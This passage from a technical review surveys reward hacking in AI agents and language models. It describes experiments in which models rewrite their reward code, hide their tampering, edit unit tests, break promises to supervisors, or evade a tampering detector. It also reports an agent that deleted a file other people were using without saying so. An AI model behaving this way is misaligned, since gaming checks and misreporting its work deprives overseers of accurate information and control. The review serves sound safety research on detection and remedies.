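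*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, works through the possible motives. A reward-seeker acts to get a high reward in the current episode, the set of actions that share a reward. An agent might instead care only about how strongly training will reinforce its present action. These two agents behave identically when each episode has a single reward at the end, as is standard for language models. A third kind, the influence-seeker, aims to be the version that developers deploy, even if that means giving up reward now.

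All of these motives can produce high scores in training, but they lead to different decisions about tampering. Suppose a bug lets an agent overwrite the number the learning algorithm uses, but the tests still fail and the logged score stays low. An agent that seeks that number would use the bug. An agent that seeks influence would have to consider whether developers would notice and choose another model.

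Redwood Research proposes an "honest test" to distinguish reward-seekers from influence-seekers. Developers put the agent in an isolated container, truthfully offer it control of its own training process and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, because it seeks reward only in the current episode. An influence-seeker should refuse. A refusal is weak evidence of influence-seeking, because a reward-seeker may also refuse if it doesn't believe the offer.

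Redwood Research doesn't count rote tricks as reward-seeking. An agent that has learned to hard-code the answers to faulty tests may do so only out of habit.

### Experiments with the reward within reach

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the best-known early test of tampering, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could score well by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished its work. The researchers then tested the model in a setting it had never been trained in, where it had access to a copy of its own training code, including the function that computed its reward.

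The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730, and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate would have produced about 137 cases in that many trials, so training on the earlier tasks made tampering more likely.

Further training could make even such rare tampering common, as with the robot's accident at the terminal, but the researchers did no training in the final setting.

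The set-up also made tampering more likely than in ordinary use. Anthropic deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for its plans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that such conditions may not arise naturally. The result can also fit either side of the dispute over motives. The model may have been pursuing reward, or it may have learned a broad habit of editing whatever file determines whether it has succeeded.

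*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, from November 2025, made tampering much easier by letting models choose their own reward. The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. They compared three conditions:

- In the control condition, an outside measure of the answer's quality set the reward.
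- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

Each training run lasted 500 rounds. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

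The update rule explains why. Suppose the model gives itself a 0.7 half the time and a 1 the other half, so the baseline is 0.85. Every 1 produces an update of +0.15 and every 0.7 an update of −0.15, regardless of the summary's quality. Training therefore makes high grades more common. It also reinforces or weakens the summary that came with each grade, but the grade is a poor indicator of quality, so the model has little chance to improve its summaries.

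The size of the effect is harder to judge. For summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so much of the gap existed without any incentive. The outside measure, ROUGE, counts how much of the wording matches a reference summary, so a good summary can score low. Reviews and arithmetic have clear answers, and the gap for both was near zero or negative in the "honest" condition. For reviews, it rose to about 0.20 when the grades set the reward.

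This counts as direct reward tampering, but the models didn't have to discover the reward process or break into it. It is as if the people in the office had asked the robot to type in its own score. Reinforcement of high numbers is enough to explain the result, without supposing that the models understood the link between the numbers and reward or wanted reward.

In a more natural case, researchers who wanted a setting for testing remedies trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve programming problems. They left it able to overwrite the function that tested its solutions, but did not tell it to do so or train it on examples of cheating. In every run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards it cheated 79% of the time in their evaluation.

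In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, models from the same family, Qwen, learned to cheat very slowly on a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that learning to cheat on one problem doesn't readily lead these models to cheat on others. A single trick that works on every problem may be easier to learn than 26 different ones.

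### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. Their method works like this:

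1. They generate thousands of realistic documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.
2. They train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
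4. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how far their behavior follows the grader.

The second authority is needed because a model may assume that everyone agrees with the grader. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed much less when those other authorities conflicted with each other. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

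They also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
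|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing the task, the odds that it broke its promise were multiplied by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said leadership preferred a finished task.

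This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model pursue its grader's approval. It fits the route Turner described, in which training reinforces thoughts about reward that the model already has. OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of some of their capabilities training. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity distinguished environments that were easy to hack from harder ones. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. A representation like that could partly serve as a planner's evaluator.

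The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents might have changed the models in other ways. The results also don't measure how common this reasoning is in products. In a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.01% of conversations.

Pursuing the grader's approval isn't tampering, either. When the late version of o3 broke its promise, it didn't alter the grader but did what it believed the grader would reward. In another transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw data indicating that the grader rewarded even ones and ignored the user. That comes close to meeting Turner's test of preferring reward to finishing the task, but the model left the reward process unchanged.

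Højmark and colleagues also examined versions of two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. During this training, both learned to tamper by editing the files containing the unit tests. Højmark's team measured how far each model's choice between two equivalent ways of writing a list shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

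Both models had learned the same kind of tampering, but one became far more responsive to its grader. Kimi may have been less likely to treat documents about OpenAI as relevant to itself, which makes the two models hard to compare directly. Even so, the fact that a model edits its tests is not reliable evidence of how strongly reward drives its behavior.

Training on overt reward hacking may also increase misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence of this. They suggest that models trained this way come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

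### What current cheating rates measure

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models working as agents. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The rates below are averages over the 25 scenarios. Those for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

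| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 opportunities to cheat has about a 55% chance of doing so at least once.

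The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, while Gray Swan measured 4.1% for the same model. The 11% rate was the lowest on CheatBench, where the next-best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

None of these figures is a rate of direct reward tampering. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. That is a serious failure, but the agent didn't touch whatever measured its success. UK AISI, the British government's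 AI Security Institute, uses an equally broad definition, under which an agent cheats if it leaves the permitted scope of its task or does something the rules forbid.

Some 2026 work distinguishes altering the grader from gaming the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) separates agents that hard-code answers to their tests from agents that hack the tests themselves. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with several kinds of shortcut, such as skipping a required check, working out the answer from nearby data, and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. Shortcut rates, which combine the different kinds, ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

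An agent that rewrites its tests during training is tampering directly with its reward signal. When a company uses a finished model, there is usually no learning algorithm running, so there is no reward to alter. The same edit then deceives the people who rely on the tests.

Cheating rates also don't show whether an agent wants reward. Reinforcement learning does seem to encourage cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased how often they exploited flaws in their tasks. But a habit could explain this increase just as well as a desire for reward. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan itself describes cheating as a habit, which models can pick up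 when satisfying a check earns them the reward even if they skipped the work.

The agents' explanations of their own behavior don't help much here. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of cheating cases came with explicit reasoning for the shortcut, and the models often presented it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. An agent may believe that, or it may have learned that such reasoning goes with a high score. To find out which, researchers would have to change what the agent believes about its grader and see whether it still takes the shortcut.

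## Which remedies work against which form?

Remedies against tampering change where the agent's feedback comes from, or which experiences it learns from. Remedies against exploitation make the planner give less weight to high scores for unfamiliar plans. A remedy for one form often does little about the other, and protecting the evaluator from tampering can also make its mistakes harder to correct.

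### When the reward signal is false in some places

In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked whether an agent can learn the intended reward from a signal that is sometimes false. In their corrupt-reward decision problem, every state s has an intended reward R(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the signal the agent receives:

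signal in s = C(s, R(s))

C leaves the intended reward R unchanged in most states. In one example, however, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C returns 1 there whatever the value of R. The robot is given neither R nor C.

An agent's failure is measured as regret, the intended reward it misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. If any true reward function R and any corruption function C are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot's experience can't show whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes, because both theories fit it equally well.

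The designers can narrow the possibilities by making sure that the signal is correct in certain states, such as the lab, and that at most q other states are corrupt. But even an agent that uses the signal only as evidence about the intended reward may still stay in a corrupt state forever, because it learns about each state's reward only while it is there. The robot, for example, observes nothing elsewhere that contradicts the reward of 1 it gets in the shower.

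The agent can avoid this problem if it also receives reports about the value of states it isn't in, an arrangement called decoupled feedback. Suppose a kitchen and a bathroom are each worth 0 or 1, and the signal is corrupt in at most one of them. In both rooms, the agent receives the same report, that the kitchen is worth 0 and the bathroom 1. The report must be right, because it could be wrong only if the signal were corrupt in both rooms. An ordinary agent receives a report only about the room it is in. If it gets a 0 in the kitchen and a 1 in the bathroom, it can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of values.

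Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the intended reward if it receives reports about every state either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q states. At most q states can be corrupt, so a majority of those reports will be correct. The office robot, for example, could ask someone in the kitchen what typing into the terminal is worth. But the proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it gets the report. A majority vote can't correct the errors of a person who misjudges skylights, because that person will misjudge them from every room.

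### Reward as evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried restricting the agent's actions. Their agent has several candidate utility functions and uses the reward signal to learn which one is right.

Without a restriction, this agent still tampers. Suppose a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to the theory that it should avoid losing and 1/3 to the theory that it should lose. A neutral position is worth 0 on either theory. A loss is worth −1 on the first and 1 on the second. The program can lock its reward sensor at 1. If it loses and locks the sensor, the resulting evidence will fit only the theory that it should lose. It therefore expects to become certain of that theory and values the plan at 1.

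Everitt and Hutter's rule allows an action only if, in every state that could follow, the agent's prediction of the signal matches the prediction implied by its candidate utility functions. The chess program is certain that a rigged sensor will show 1, but its candidates give only a 1/3 chance of a 1 after a loss, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing without rigging the sensor is worth 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that, in general, an agent restricted by this rule values its options by its present beliefs about utility and gains nothing by manipulating the evidence.

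In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule limited the restricted agent to states where the sensor showed the true reward.

The theory covers only one action and one reward, and the designers must give the agent starting beliefs about utility that agree with its predictions of honest rewards. In the toy test, Everitt and Hutter derived those beliefs from two states they knew to be honest. The rule also does not prevent exploitation. If every candidate utility function overrates the skylight, the robot will still park there.

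### Scoring an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied decoupling to neural networks. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its later consequences, and the agent tries to maximise only the next score, so it has no reason to set up later tampering. At each step the agent also draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The learning algorithm uses the score only for the action the agent asked about.

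Suppose the office robot is equally likely to clean or to type. The supervisor scores cleaning 1 and typing 0, but typing also adds 10 to whatever score the terminal records.

| What the supervisor scores | Average score for cleaning | Average score for typing |
|---|---|---|
| The action the robot carries out | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

With separate draws, the robot types during half of its questions about cleaning and half of its questions about typing. Both averages rise by 5, so the average for cleaning stays higher.

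This works because tampering changes every answer by the same amount. Under that assumption, Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average update to the policy. If the robot could instead make the terminal record 10 for every question about typing and 0 for every other question, typing would average 5 and cleaning 0.5.

They tested the method on a simulator for studying tampering, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues introduced in *REALab* (2020). The simulator stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. In the main task, the agent should gather small apples worth 1 and then unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback is ever off by more than 10.

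| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on feedback the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval alone brought most of the improvement. The agent in the third row ignored the blocks unless its route to the apples passed close to one, in which case it picked that block up. Separate draws removed this behavior too.

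An agent can exploit the errors of a learned detector, just as it can exploit those of a learned reward model. The detector was a network that penalised the agent when it recognised tampering. It caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, but the agent that trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

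Decoupled approval requires a supervisor who can foresee an action's consequences. In these experiments, the scores came from a network trained on the correct rewards, which designers of a real system wouldn't have. A supervisor who overrates skylights would send the robot to the skylight, so the method doesn't protect against exploitation. The agents in the experiments also weren't planners, though the argument about separate draws doesn't depend on how an agent chooses its actions.

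### Forecasting what an experience will teach

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* needs no supervisor during training. It builds on current-reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges plans by its present reward function, and applies the idea to learning. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, it predicts how that experience would change its behaviour. The method, MCVL, works like this:

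1. The agent acts and records the state, its action, the reward signal and the next state.
2. If the signal is close to what its reward model predicted, it stores the experience for training.
3. If not, it makes two copies of its networks and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
4. It simulates how each copy would behave from the same starting states. It scores both with its present reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
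5. If the copy that trained on the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards it and restarts the episode.

Suppose the office robot accidentally enters a 10 at the terminal, although its reward model predicted 0. The robot compares a copy of itself that learns from the 10 with one that doesn't. The first copy starts typing at the terminal, and the current evaluator scores that behaviour at 0. The second keeps cleaning and scores 0.9. The robot therefore discards the experience, so the accident doesn't teach it to tamper.

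The copies have to train until their behaviour changes, which took between 500 and 7,500 updates in the gridworlds. Comparing the agent before and after a single update didn't reliably prevent hacking, because by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its evaluator had already learned to rate the hack highly.

MCVL comes with a guarantee. Suppose the frozen score for each copy is within ε of the total intended reward that copy would really earn. The agent then always discards an experience that would lower the intended reward by more than 2ε, and never discards one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because the score may be ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other. If the simulation is accurate, ε is at most

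(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error on a single step, ε_Q is the value function's largest error, n is the number of simulated steps and γ is the discount factor. With the usual gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, if the errors are 0.05 in the reward model and 1 in the value function, ε can be as large as 1. The guarantee then covers only changes larger than 2, and the highest possible total is 20. In practice the two copies' errors partly cancel, because the same evaluator scores both. But the guarantee applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could add up.

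The researchers tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a way to hack the reward:

| Task | The hack |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Keep pressing a cell that pays 5, which moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
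| Reacher, a robot arm | Hold the arm in one small area to collect a bonus of 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Move fast and hit the ground hard, so that a faulty sensor adds reward |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Run fast with its front end low, so that a faulty sensor adds reward |

Each agent was trained ten times from different random starting points. The ordinary learning algorithms hacked the reward, while MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained directly on the intended reward.

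These results depend on the agent learning its first evaluator from data free of hacks. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions with the hack removed. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the hack. Without this initial training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm. In Box Moving, 300 training steps on clean data were enough in all ten runs.

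MCVL also needs a world model that stays accurate when the agent tampers with its observations. In Tomato Watering, a simulation based on the agent's observations would show every tomato watered after the agent used the bucket, and even a correct evaluator would give that a high score. The researchers therefore supplied a model that tracks the real tomatoes. They used the environment's true rules in the other main experiments too, and tried a learned world model only in Box Moving, where it worked. The extra forecasting made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

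### Penalties for uncertainty

Designers often subtract an uncertainty penalty from each plan's score to stop the planner from exploiting its models. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a well-known version called MOPO, which trains several world models and lowers the imagined reward in proportion to their uncertainty. Models trained on the same data tend to agree where data was plentiful and disagree elsewhere.

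The same method can protect a reward model. Suppose the robot has five reward models, which predict −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the skylight. The average is 3 and the standard deviation about 2.8. For cleaning, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation about 0.1. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the skylight scores 0.2 and cleaning 0.8, so the robot cleans. But if all five models had learned that brighter is better and predicted 3 for the skylight, the standard deviation would be zero and the planner would subtract nothing.

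In their best-of-n experiments, Yu and colleagues penalized unusual answers by subtracting a second network's measure of how unusual each answer was from the reward model's score. With 512 answers, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on school mathematics and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the mixed reasoning problems. Accuracy depended on which features the second network predicted. On school mathematics, the best accuracy with 512 answers was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's own internal features and 74.9% when it predicted those of a random network.

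Penalising disagreement between world models can also make planning worse. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, studied a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles. As the penalty increased, collisions rose from 26% to 34%. The models disagreed most where the future was hard to predict, which had little to do with where the obstacles were, so the penalty pushed the robot onto predictable routes that sometimes ran close to hazards. When Wang instead penalised plans that came close to an obstacle, collisions fell to 1%.

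However, the planner's score counted only the distance to the goal and the penalty. The penalty therefore had to substitute for a missing part of the reward, which is different from correcting overrated plans. Wang also expects uncertainty penalties to work better where the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth.

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a stronger penalty narrowed the gap between a robot's imagined and simulated rewards but also lowered the reward the robot could find in imagination. The planner may also get around the measure of uncertainty, as it did with the novelty scores in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. The round-trip check worked better there, but it can't help with the skylight, where the reward model is wrong even though the predictions are right.

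Uncertainty penalties give only temporary protection against tampering. Before the robot has touched the terminal, its models may disagree about what reward typing would produce, and the penalty may keep it away. After it has typed 10 several times, the models will all predict a reward of 10, and the penalty will be close to 0.

### Staying near familiar behaviour

Designers can also make a planner prefer actions that the agent, or the people it learned from, often took before. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) uses a common formula for this:

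chance of choosing a ∝ (how often past behaviour chose a) × exp(predicted value of a / β)

The planner copies past behaviour when β is very large and picks the action with the highest predicted value when β is close to 0. Suppose cleaning made up 99.9% of past behaviour and going to the skylight 0.1%, with predicted values of 0.9 and 3 respectively. The robot then goes to the skylight 0.8% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.2.

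The formula would suppress a rare plan that was really worth 3 just as strongly. Yu and colleagues similarly object that methods that keep a language model's answers close to its usual ones are too conservative. The right β is also hard to find because, as *MONA* (2025) points out, designers can't easily judge how much restraint they need if they can't detect the hacking.

Some recent planners benefit from staying near familiar actions. In *PRISM* (2026), a network trained to suggest plausible actions raised success from 57% to 89% on Push-T and from 44% to 79% on Cube, in the largest of three settings. The planner without suggestions did about equally well in all three settings, so the network may have helped more by finding good plans than by avoiding overrated ones. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* tested a simpler limit, keeping actions within the range of the training data. Success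 rose from 39% to 52% on Wall but fell from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom.

Penalising departures from a familiar, safe policy is a weak defence against tampering when tampering greatly increases the reward signal. Suppose the safe policy earns a signal of 0.5, the intended policy earns 1, and a tampering policy earns 10. The intended policy differs from the safe one by 1 unit, and the tampering policy by 2. If the penalty is λ per unit of difference, the intended policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 0.5, and beats tampering only if λ is above 9. So no value of λ makes the agent choose the intended policy.

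The MCVL paper reports a search for a workable λ in its gridworlds, using several ways of measuring the difference. The search never found one in Rocks and Diamonds. It found one in at most 30% of runs in Tomato Watering and at most 60% in Box Moving. Absent Supervisor was easier, with a workable λ in 40% to 100% of runs.

### Choosing at random among good plans

Jessica Taylor's quantilisation limits how hard the planner optimises. The agent takes a set of plans from a source the designers trust, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top share. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

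If the robot has 1,000 plans and the skylight scores highest, an ordinary planner always picks it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 100 has a 1% chance of doing so, but over 100 independent choices the chance of at least one visit to the skylight rises to 63%. Quantilisation also works poorly when good plans are rare. If only five of the 1,000 plans clean the floor, the robot will clean at most 5% of the time.

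Everitt and colleagues studied a version that first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose signal is above a threshold, and stays there. If good states are plentiful, a suitable threshold keeps its average regret per step below

1 − (1 − √(share of corrupt states))²

With 0.1% of states corrupt, it loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward.

One test of quantilisers used a small grid whose goal tiles were worth 0.9. One corrupt tile gave a signal of 1 but was really worth 0. A standard learner settled on the corrupt tile and averaged an intended reward of 0.01. A learner that chose actions at random but favoured those with higher values averaged 0.11. The best quantiliser averaged 0.77 over 100 runs. Its average and spread are consistent with it ending up on the corrupt tile in about 15 runs and on a goal tile in the rest.

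Quantilisation can reduce both forms of reward hacking, because it works the same way whether a high score comes from a false signal or a wrong prediction. But good plans must outnumber bad ones among those that score highest. The designers also need a trusted source of plans, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where that would come from.

### Protecting the evaluator without protecting its mistakes

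Using the current evaluator as the judge removes a motive to tamper, but it also gives the evaluator's errors more influence. Suppose a robot with MCVL expects a reward of 3 under the skylight and receives 0. The surprise triggers a check, in which a frozen copy of the evaluator scores two versions of the robot. The version that learns from the 0 goes back to cleaning and scores 0.9, while the version that ignores it stays under the skylight and scores 3. The robot therefore discards the 0 and keeps a mistake that ordinary learning would have corrected after two visits. The researchers acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences.

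Freezing a reward model protects it from tampering but doesn't correct its errors. In one comparison, the reward model was frozen after it had trained on the clean data, the check was removed, and the agent kept learning from the frozen model's rewards. The agent matched an agent trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, its performance collapsed because the frozen model was wrong. In one of the ten Ant runs, the agent found errors in the model and drove the predicted reward far above anything it could really earn, while its real performance collapsed.

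If the designers let the evaluator keep learning from the reward signal, it will correct its errors, but it will also score tampering more highly as it comes to match the signal more closely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining remedies, because limiting the agent's search doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

An uncertainty penalty could help MCVL in the skylight case. It lowers the skylight's score to 0.2, so both copies clean the floor and get the same score. The robot then keeps the 0 and learns from it. Decoupled feedback could help with both forms. If a person is told about the skylight and terminal plans and gives each a 0, the evaluator becomes more accurate about the intended reward, and the robot isn't rewarded for typing. But a person can score only a tiny share of the plans a planner imagines, so the evaluator still has to predict scores for the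 rest without feedback.
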